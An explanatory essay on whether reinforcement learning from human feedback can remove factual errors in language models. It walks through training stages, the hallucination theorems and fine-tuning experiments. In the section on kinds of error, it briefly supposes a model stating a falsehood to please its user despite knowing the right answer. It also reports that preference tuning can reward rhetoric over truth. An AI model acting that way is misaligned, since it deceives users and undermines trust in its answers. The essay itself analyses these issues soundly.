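# Can reinforcement learning from human feedback fix factual errors in language models, or is a structured belief store needed?

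## The question and the argument behind it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one word at a time, each time choosing a likely next word based on the words before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Most of what they write is fluent and much of it is correct, but they sometimes state something false just as confidently, and a reader can't tell from the wording. Researchers call these plausible, confident falsehoods hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes how the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, they got three wrong dates.

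Developers already train language models further after the first stage, largely on human judgements of which answers are better. One view is that better rewards in this later training can fix the models' factual errors. The opposing view is that the errors follow from how the models are built, so a reliable system needs an explicit record, which a language model alone lacks, of the claims it treats as true and the evidence for them.

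### How a language model is trained

Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program feeds it passages of text, mostly from the web, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The statements in this text aren't labeled true or false, as OpenAI points out, so the program adjusts the weights in the same way for false sentences as for true ones.

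A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would, instead of answering it. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on good answers that people have written or selected. The model still learns by predicting the next token, and training continues until its responses resemble the examples.

Writing good answers is slow, and choosing between two answers is quicker, so developers next collect comparisons. In the work behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers held conversations with an assistant and saw two possible replies at each step. Those working on helpfulness had to pick the "more helpful and honest" reply, so a single choice had to cover both qualities. Because nobody can collect a human verdict on every answer a model might give, developers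 train a second model, the reward model, to predict the verdicts. It gives each answer a score *r*, and in the usual set-up the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean that people are expected to split evenly between the two answers, and a two-point lead for A means that about 88% are expected to choose A. Truth affects the score only to the extent that it influenced the people who made the comparisons.

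In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Where a program can check an answer against a known solution, developers can reward correctness instead of human preferences.

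Direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that Dietterich (2024) lists alongside RLHF in his lecture slides, uses the same human comparisons without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one.

### What counts as a factual error

A factual error is a false statement about the world by a model, whatever the cause. "Hallucination" is often used more broadly. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, applies the word to output that conflicts with the user's input, the model's own earlier text, or the facts. Its example of a factual conflict is a model that named Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, when his mother was Dulce of Barcelona. The survey also counts every unverifiable claim as a factual conflict, but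 such a claim may be true and therefore not a factual error.

Unfaithfulness to a supplied document is a separate fault. In one of the survey's examples, a user asks for a summary of a passage about his friend Hill, and the model writes about Lucas instead. Faithfulness is judged against the document rather than the facts, so a faithful summary repeats any mistakes in the document, and an unfaithful one can correct them by accident.

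Lying differs again, because it depends on what the speaker believes. A model that repeats a popular myth absorbed in pretraining makes a factual error but isn't lying. If the weights held the right answer and the model gave another to please its user, that would be closer to lying, if such systems can lie at all. The two cases also need different remedies, because only the model repeating the myth needs information it doesn't already have.

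Outdated knowledge is a separate cause of factual errors. As *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains for life scientists, training text ends at a fixed cutoff date, and a sentence that was true before the cutoff can become false after it. A model may name last year's minister even though it reproduces its training text accurately. Nothing in the earlier text could have prevented that error. Eric Mitchell, in his doctoral dissertation at Stanford, therefore studied ways to update a trained model, either by changing its weights with a learned optimizer or by retrieving a description of what has changed.

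### Right answers, wrong answers and silence

For questions with one right answer, OpenAI sorts responses into accurate answers, errors, and abstentions, in which the model gives no specific answer. The accuracy, error and abstention rates are each type's share of all questions. They add up to 100%, but accuracy alone doesn't determine the error rate. The first two rows below are invented to show this. The last two are figures OpenAI published for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

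| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Model B (invented) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

A and B are equally accurate, but a person who acts on A's answers goes wrong 60 times in 100, while a person who acts on B's goes wrong 10 times in the 50 cases where B answers. The difference between the two real models is nearly as large. o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but made almost three times as many errors. When it answered, it was right about 24% of the time, against 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

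A model that replies "I don't know" to every question makes no factual errors, but it is useless. To show that a method fixes factual errors, researchers therefore have to report both how often the system is wrong and how often it answers.

### What a belief store is

A belief store is an explicit, editable record of the statements a system treats as true, kept outside the model's weights. A language model's weights hold a fact such as a public swimming pool's opening time only as a tendency, spread across many weights, to put "seven" after "the pool opens at". There is no entry to look up or correct, and a differently worded question may produce "eight". The chatbot that gave three dissertation titles for one man shows how much such answers can vary. Even a correct answer may change with the surrounding context, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Illusions of Confidence?* that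 a model must keep to the truth through such changes to be dependable.

Retrieval instead fetches outside text and gives it to the model before it answers. The model might receive two web pages, one with seven o'clock and the other with eight. Both are other people's claims, and the system has not settled on either. The pages are not kept after the answer, so the process starts again with the next user's question.

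A belief store would have one entry saying that the pool opens at eight, based on a council notice from March, and that this replaced an earlier entry of seven. Anyone can read, dispute or delete that entry, and the system can use it again later. *NARS GPT*, an open-source program, is a working example. It uses the language model GPT-4 to turn sentences into logical statements, keeps these in a long-term memory, and can show which stored items support a conclusion and how certain that conclusion is. A store can still hold falsehoods, and an explicit record makes them easier to find but not necessarily rarer.

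### The argument in five premises

The case for a belief store runs as follows.

1. Pretraining leaves errors on identifiable kinds of fact.
2. Later training changes what a model does with its knowledge more than it changes what the model knows.
3. Human preference is a poor signal of truth.
4. Even a reward tied to truth trades errors against silence. It can teach a model to withhold a doubtful answer, but the missing fact stays missing.
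5. An explicit belief store supplies what is missing.

Therefore a factually reliable system needs an explicit belief store.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give mathematical support for premise 1 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They show that pretraining unavoidably produces errors when facts lack repeated support in the training text, even if the text itself contains no errors. Premise 2 is somewhat plausible because pretraining uses far more data than human feedback does. OpenAI pretrained GPT-3 on roughly 300 billion tokens, whereas WebGPT, a question-answering model built on it, used about 20,000 human comparisons. However, tokens and comparisons are not directly comparable, and a small amount of training can change behaviour a great deal, so only experiments on what fine-tuned models know can settle whether premise 2 is true.

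In support of premise 3, Mitchell reports that annotators often prefer an eloquent answer to a more factual one, which leads to "models optimized for rhetoric rather than truth". But when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs". Both can be right, because annotators who often prefer a less factual answer may still favour the truth on average. Premise 3 requires only that their preferences be too unreliable to fix the remaining factual errors.

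*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) offers an alternative to the two bad options that premise 4 seems to leave. A model can give its best guess and state how confident it is. If the model is calibrated, 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are correct. This is more useful to the reader than silence, but it doesn't add any facts that the model lacked.

People often conflate three claims in this argument. The first is premise 1, that the errors are systematic. The second is that preference tuning alone cannot remove them. Premises 1 to 3 are meant to establish this, and premise 4 extends it to rewards for truth. The third is the conclusion that a structured store is necessary. A reader can accept the first two claims and reject the third.

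The reason is a gap between premise 5 and the conclusion. Premise 5 is that a store would help, but a store is needed only if nothing else would do as well. Alternatives include a search engine consulted before each answer, a second model that checks claims, and a model that abstains when it should. It is fairly easy to test whether a store helps by adding one to a system and checking whether the system makes fewer errors while answering as many questions. It is much harder to establish that a store is needed, since a single system that did equally well without one would refute the claim. The answer also depends on the system's purpose. If a hospital requires that every statement have a traceable source and that staff can withdraw it, then some explicit record is necessary almost by definition, but that requirement is about auditing, and meeting it doesn't change the error rate.

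### Who leans which way

Douglas Lenat and Gary Marcus come closest to the full conclusion. Lenat founded Cyc, a long-running project to write common sense down in logical form, and Marcus is a cognitive scientist. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), they argue that any trustworthy general AI will need to combine a language model with curated, explicit knowledge whose origin people can audit. The need they describe covers sixteen capabilities, including explanation and ethics, so their argument is about much more than factual error.

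Pei Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, in which every belief carries a measure of the evidence for it and stays open to revision. Wang (2025) writes in *A Logical Model of Intelligence* that these beliefs summarize the system's experience rather than describe the world as it is, so they are not guaranteed to be true. Patrick Hammer works on putting the same theory into practice, and in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* (2022) he argues for systems that reason and learn in real time with limited resources.

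Jacob Hilton, a co-author of WebGPT, leaned toward RLHF. In 2022 he guessed, in what he called speculation, that about a hundred times more RLHF, with care over what it rewards, would be plenty to make models of that time express calibrated uncertainty well.

OpenAI accepts the first premise and has proved a version of it, but rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, on the grounds that a language model can abstain when it is uncertain. These positions are consistent because the proof is about the errors that remain after a model is trained to predict the next word, and a finished system can still abstain instead of giving a wrong answer.

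## Why next-word training leaves factual errors

The main support for premise 1 is the proof by Kalai and colleagues that pretraining leads to errors even when the text contains none. The proof covers models that fit a large but limited body of text well. The result isn't obvious, because some models never err, such as one that always abstains or one that copies out random passages of error-free text. A model with exactly the same probabilities as the text would also make no errors, but it would need an impractical amount of data.

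### Writing statements and judging them

The argument compares writing statements with judging whether given statements are valid. A finite collection of plausible statements consists of a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training text follows a probability distribution p over these statements, which gives the errors a probability of zero. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂. The model's error rate, err, is the chance that a statement it writes is false, which equals the total probability that p̂ gives to the statements in E.

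Kalai and colleagues call the judging task Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and the other half are errors, each equally likely. Any language model can serve as the judge without further training. If the model's probability of writing a statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the statement gets the label "valid", and otherwise it gets the label "error". The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of test statements with the wrong label. Theorem 1 connects the two tasks:

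err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, concerns the statements to which the model assigns a probability above the 1/|E| threshold. It is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the training text, so it is zero when the two shares are equal.

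The proof treats the wrong labels on each side of the threshold separately. A false statement that the model labels "valid" appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as large. Mistakes above the threshold therefore add at least twice as much to the model's rate of writing false statements as to its error rate on the test.

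Below the threshold, the mistakes are true statements that the model labels "error". Their share of the test is half their share of the training text. If δ is small, the model's own output falls below the threshold about as often as the training text does. All but a very small part of the output below the threshold must be false, because there are only |V| true statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

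For example, suppose a model asked for a stranger's birthday gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date "error", including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the true rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

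If the model instead always named one particular wrong date, it would be wrong every time, but δ would be 1 and the bound would drop to zero. A large δ means only that the theorem no longer rules out accuracy, not that the model is accurate.

After pretraining, δ should be small. Pretraining minimizes a loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. If a model produced its high-probability statements too often, scaling all their probabilities down by a common factor would lower the loss, so the loss would not yet be at a minimum. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the size of the loss's slope with respect to that factor, and the slope is zero at a minimum. A small δ is also a weak condition, since the model that spread its guesses evenly over the year meets it without having learned any facts.

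This property is called calibration, but it differs from the calibration of stated confidence. It requires high-probability statements to occur as often in the model's output as in the training text. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure can state its confidence accurately and still be badly calibrated in this sense.

OpenAI attributes the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, and adds that a particular architecture can introduce more. The proof does not depend on producing one word at a time or on the Transformer, the network design behind current chatbots. A quite different kind of network with the same training goal would also make these errors, which slightly corrects the view that they follow from how the models are built.

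### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 does not specify which statements a model will misjudge. A good model can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues quantify such patternless facts with a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed.

Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, 20 of them of species recorded only once. By Turing's estimate, the next sighting has a 20% chance of being a new species. This is because if you remove one of the 100 sightings at random, its species will be missing from the other 99 only if it was recorded once, and the chance of that is 20%. The missing mass is the probability that the next observation is something the sample doesn't contain.

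The singleton rate, sr, applies the same count to questions. It is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the total number of training examples. If a training set contains Einstein's birthday four times and an obscure chemist's once, half of its facts are singletons, but the singleton rate is one in five because N counts every repetition.

Theorem 3 is about what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. For each question, chance picks one right answer from a fixed list, with every answer equally likely and no connection between one question and another. The training text either gives that answer or abstains. Whatever the training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

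err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). There is also a perfectly calibrated method for which, again with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≤ sr − sr/(|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

with |E_c| now the largest such number.

For birthdays, |E_c| is 364. Take a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, so that δ is zero. The term 2/364 takes off 0.55 percentage points. The square root of N is 10,000 and its natural logarithm is about 18.4, so the next term is about 145.5/10,000, or 1.46 points. This leaves a lower bound of 18.0%. For the upper bound, 20%/365 takes off 0.05 points and 13/10,000 adds 0.13, which gives 20.1%. The bounds are much further apart with less data:

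| Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The lower bound holds for every calibrated model, regardless of how it was trained, but the upper bound describes a single, very good method, so a real model can do much worse than 20%. The lower bound is also informative only when each question has many possible wrong answers. With only ten per question, the term 2/|E_c| is 20% and cancels the singleton rate.

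The method behind the upper bound, which Kalai and colleagues describe in their supplement, memorizes every answer in the training data. For a question that the data never answered, it abstains as often as the text would and otherwise picks an answer at random. It therefore gets the birthdays that appeared only once (the singletons) right, and all its errors are about people whose birthdays never appeared. The singletons matter only because their number shows how many such people there are. In practice, a model may also fail to retain a birthday that appeared once, which would add to the errors.

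The proof of the lower bound also uses the fact that a trained model cannot depend on an answer that wasn't in its data. Such an answer can be treated as if it were chosen at random after training, so the model's labels for that question in the Is-It-Valid test are wrong half the time on average. The misclassification rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass. Theorem 1 doubles this rate to bound the model's rate of generated errors, which is therefore at least about the full missing mass.

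Developers can't solve the problem by adding plenty of "I don't know" answers to the training text, because the bound in Theorem 3 holds even when the text includes them. A calibrated model abstains on a question about as often as the people who wrote the text did, and they abstained because of gaps in their own knowledge, which differ from the gaps in the model's data.

### Invented references and miscounted letters

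The singleton bound does not explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, in which a model invents a book or article. Authors advertise their work, so a title tends to appear on a personal web page, a curriculum vitae, a publication server and in other people's reference lists. Few titles should therefore be singletons, which should make the bound low, yet models have often invented references.

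Kalai and colleagues attribute this to poor representation, meaning that the titles are in the training data but a neural network stores them less reliably than a database would. They do not test this explanation. If it is right, these errors come from a defect in how models store information, which a belief store might address directly.

Counting letters is another case of a poor model. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Other models gave answers as high as 7. The right answer is 1, and finding it requires no rare fact. Models receive text as tokens, here D/EEP/SEE/K, so they have no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right. OpenAI assumes that the two models had similar training data. If so, the improvement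 came from a better model and not from more facts.

Theorem 1 does cover errors of this kind, using a different quantity called opt. This is the lowest misclassification rate that a given type of model could achieve across all choices of weights and threshold. When each question has one right answer among C choices and the model must answer, its error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) × opt.

Trigram models, for example, are older programs that predicted each word from the previous two. To complete either "She lost it and was completely out of…" or "He lost it and was completely out of…", such a program uses only the words "out of", so it can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should come next. It can score at most 50% on the judging test, so with two choices it makes errors at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

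OpenAI lists other causes of error that neither bound explains on its own. Models repeat falsehoods from their training text. They also fail on questions unlike anything in that text, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. And they fail on problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, such as breaking strong encryption.

### The earlier theorem and an experimental test

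The singleton bound has a predecessor. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered a model that writes without any question to answer and never abstains. Their examples were everyday reports, such as that a certain woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They called a fact that appears exactly once in the training data a monofact, and showed that with a probability of at least 99%

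hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The simplest version rests on a "regularity" assumption, that all the statements missing from the data are on average equally likely to be true. Theorem 3 adds questions and abstentions to this picture.

Kalai and Vempala wrote that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. They saw no statistical reason for a model to err on systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, because a model can learn the rule. They use "systematic" for facts that follow rules, whereas the errors in premise 1 are systematic in the sense that they fall mostly on facts that don't follow any.

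Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation first with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. Each training set had 10,000 records from a film database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They raised the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated, and the share of false records in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

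The hallucination rate rose with the monofact rate, as the theorem implies, but only about half as fast. Miscalibration, which the theorem subtracts from the monofact rate, also rose in these models. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relation varied a good deal with the type of model and the data, so they treat the bound as a qualitative guide. A monofact rate of 20% in a real corpus therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 20% of answers will be false.

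They then fine-tuned four small Transformer models on invented biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained at lower rates again hallucinated less. To test the calibration term, they held the monofact rate at 27.65% and deliberately made the model overconfident about a random 5% of the examples by repeating them ten times late in training. In T5-Small, one of the four models, hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same.

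The same late repetition increased hallucinations in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repeating examples early in training instead cut their hallucinations by 8–10%. Repetition may also make a model mention the repeated facts too often.

These experiments support the link between rare facts and false output, but the models were small and learned the facts in fine-tuning or from simple tables, not in pretraining on the web. The published paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, which are the initials and employers of the theorem's two authors. A test on a large pretraining corpus by people unconnected to the theorem would be stronger evidence.

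### What the bound takes for granted

The bound's most important limit is that it applies to calibrated models, and a finished chatbot needn't be calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-aligned model shouldn't hallucinate and so should be poorly calibrated in their sense. If a model abstained on every birthday it hadn't learned, its output would no longer match the training text, δ would be large, and the theorem would allow an error rate of zero. Whether later training produces such a model depends partly on whether developers' tests reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue most now do.

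Real facts are also less random than Theorem 3 requires. A person's name is a clue to where they were born, and the properties of known materials are a clue to those of new ones. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that under Kalai and Vempala's regularity assumption, a model could almost never discover a truth missing from its data. They replace the assumption with a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true. On that frontier, the ratio of true to false statements in the model's output lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If the probability is one half throughout, the model makes one discovery for every falsehood.

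Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the idea by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They counted an output as a discovery when it exactly matched a target in a test set newer than the model's training data. Training sets with more monofacts consistently led to more discoveries, so the rare facts that the earlier theorem links to hallucination are also associated with discovering new truths.

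This objection weakens the number in Theorem 3 but not Theorem 1, which doesn't require facts to be random. Any pattern that helps a model guess also helps it tell valid statements from errors, which lowers err_iiv and therefore the bound. If half of all guesses about unseen facts in a field were right, a singleton rate of 20% would correspond to an error rate closer to 10% than 20%. Birthdays follow almost no pattern, so the original figure still applies to them.

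A third difficulty is defining what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the documents could produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. Theorem 1 avoids this problem because E can be any set of errors, including the plausible statements that are false, provided that the training text contains none of them. Real text contains many such errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate further.

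### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers and journalists have been persuaded that no language model can ever be free of hallucinations by a separate argument from computability theory, the study of what programs can calculate in principle. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) imagine a truth function f that gives exactly one correct output for every question. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f on at least one question.

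The proof is a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. One list contains all the models of some class, at every stage of their training: h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. Another contains all possible questions: s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. A truth function then defines the correct answer to s₀ as something other than h₀'s output, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s output, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the outputs of all the earlier models on the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. The same argument works for any single model, using a list that contains only that model.

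This proves that no model is right under every possible truth function. It doesn't give an error rate or show that any model is wrong about the actual world, because the function the models fail on is constructed from their own answers. Xu and colleagues also identify real tasks beyond current models, such as listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet, which takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. But looking up a birthday doesn't require that kind of computation, and they acknowledge that their result doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computing power.

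OpenAI replies with a counterexample: a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It could answer whatever they cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. The disagreement is largely about whether "I don't know" is an error. Under the formal definition, any output other than f's counts as a hallucination, although Xu and colleagues grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates. OpenAI's program would avoid falsehoods but leave most questions unanswered.

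Another reply is that a model's errors could be infinite in number but still rare. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that an infinite set can have a tiny probability. If the number 0 has probability 1/2, the number 1 has 1/4, and each later number has half the probability of the one before, then there are infinitely many numbers from 21 upwards, but their combined probability is less than one in a million. Similarly, a model could fail on infinitely many questions that almost nobody asks.

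Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the truth function and however people choose their questions. The method in their proof memorizes every answer in the data and returns a blank for any other question. The data must therefore include nearly every question short enough to be likely, and there are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of just twenty letters. They admit that the amount of data can be huge and don't recommend the method. They argue that hallucinations in practice must come from the data or the algorithm, not from the diagonal argument.

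Both results are correct, and neither favours a belief store. Suzuki and colleagues' version of the impossibility theorem covers every deterministic program that turns text into text, including a language model joined to a store with fixed contents. Xu and colleagues exempt systems that receive outside knowledge, because these learn about the truth function f from something other than training examples. They call such knowledge a potentially effective remedy, but a model joined to a store that nobody updates would still give wrong answers for some truth function.

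### How far the first premise holds

Premise 1 holds best for facts that no pattern predicts, that the training text mentions rarely or never, and that have many equally plausible alternatives. Examples include the birthday of someone with a single obituary and a detail from the minutes of a town meeting. A model with only pretraining must get such facts wrong at a rate that one can estimate by counting. By contrast, nearly all country capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Models also repeatedly invent references and miscount letters, but for these errors there is only a plausible diagnosis and some examples, not a measured rate.

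The number of errors this implies in practice is much less certain. The 20% in the birthday example is an assumption, and Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that half of all everyday posts might be one-offs is hypothetical. They also observe that in many collections a constant share of the distinct names or words appears only once, however large the collection grows. But the singleton rate is a share of all examples, counting repeats, so it can shrink as more examples of the common items are added.

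How much a belief store could help also depends on the kind of error. A store built from the same training text would lack the same birthdays, and could at most show that there is no entry for them. It could help more with references, because the titles are already in the text. Kalai and Vempala note that consulting a database of facts could help with references even if the database held nothing beyond the training data.

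## What a model knows, and what fine-tuning can change

According to premise 2, training after pretraining changes what a model does with its knowledge more than it changes the knowledge. How much this limits developers depends on why an answer was wrong. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A model that names another band may lack the fact. It may also hold the fact but fail to recall it here, since some models can say where Oasis first played but can't answer the reverse question. Or it may hold a falsehood, perhaps a legend that its training text repeated often.

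Reinforcement learning works on answers that the model itself produces, so it can't reward a right answer that never comes up. If the model lacks the fact, no reward or penalty will supply "Oasis". If the model has the fact but seldom states it, rewarding the right answer when it appears can make it the usual one. Rewards can also displace a falsehood, provided that the model sometimes gives the true answer and whoever scores the answers recognizes it as true. If the scorers believe the falsehood too, training strengthens it.

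### Schulman's account of guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a version of premise 2 in a 2023 talk on truthfulness, which The Decoder reported. In his account, a pretrained network holds something like a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Fine-tuning then learns a function that turns the graph's contents into answers. Suppose a fine-tuning example pairs the question "What genre is *Star Wars*?" with the answer "sci-fi". If the graph already contains that link, the model learns to find and state it, not a new fact.

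Now suppose another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. The answer, "Solo", is correct, but if the film isn't in the model's graph, the example teaches the model to produce a title without any basis for it. Fine-tuning on only correct examples can therefore teach a model to make things up. Schulman added that training on wrong answers can have the opposite effect and lead a model to withhold facts that are in its graph.

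The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know what the network contains. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more for the same reason. He proposed reinforcement learning as part of the remedy. Examples can show a model how to admit uncertainty, and rewards can teach it when to do so, but he thought the rankings OpenAI then used gave too coarse a signal.

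### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it questions built from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collecting the model's top answer and 16 random samples for each set. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

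The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the point of best performance on separate questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it had become worse at other questions. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results:

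accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

Accuracy is in percent, and the two quantities in brackets are shares of the whole fine-tuning set. Accuracy falls by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional tenth of the set that consists of previously unknown facts that the model has learned. It fell most in a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts. On test questions where the original model's top answer had always been right, this model scored 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes through the fine-tuning set.

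Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, learning where one thing is located could make the model worse at naming the founder of another. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without support, as Schulman's account predicts. They also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a set where half the facts were unknown. With early stopping, the model then gave about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 43 and 57 before the change.

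These results came from one model and from supervised fine-tuning, not from training with rewards. Later work has confirmed the effect but questioned whether a habit of guessing explains it. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) considers two other explanations, a shortage of capacity and interference between new facts and similar old ones, and finds that interference is a main cause. After a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, was in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. A general habit of guessing should have caused the same mistakes when the model learned that "Loc_fcfb42" was in Greece, but it made no such mistakes, even after learning many facts of this kind.

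Interference also fits the earlier results. On the kinds of question absent from fine-tuning, the penalty for learning unknown facts was 3.0 instead of 8.3, so most of the harm stayed close to the new material. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a related effect, in which the names in newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. If interference is the cause, developers may be able to add facts without the damage. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reports that a model learned new facts and kept the old ones through self-distillation, which uses the model's own earlier outputs to limit how much it changes.

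### Beliefs and hidden knowledge

*Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2025) defines a belief as any proposition that a model treats as true, whether or not it is. In the paper's example, a model combines "fish have gills" with "swallows fly as if swimming" and concludes that swallows are fish, a claim that no training text contained. A model can hold a belief in this sense without anything like human conviction. But it can treat a claim as true in its answers, its reasoning or its internal calculations, and these don't always agree.

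Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured one such disagreement. For each question they gathered plausible answers and formed every possible pair of a right answer and a wrong one. A model's knowledge is then the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

The score can come from the model's visible behaviour, such as the probability that it writes the answer, or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's intermediate calculations to estimate whether an answer is right.

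One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones makes eight pairs. The probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, the "True" test ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

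Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the probe always did better than the best visible score, by 14% for Llama, 57% for Gemma and 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

A probe shows that a separate classifier can find the information in the model, but not that the model uses it. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest out of 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, because the right answer often wasn't among them.

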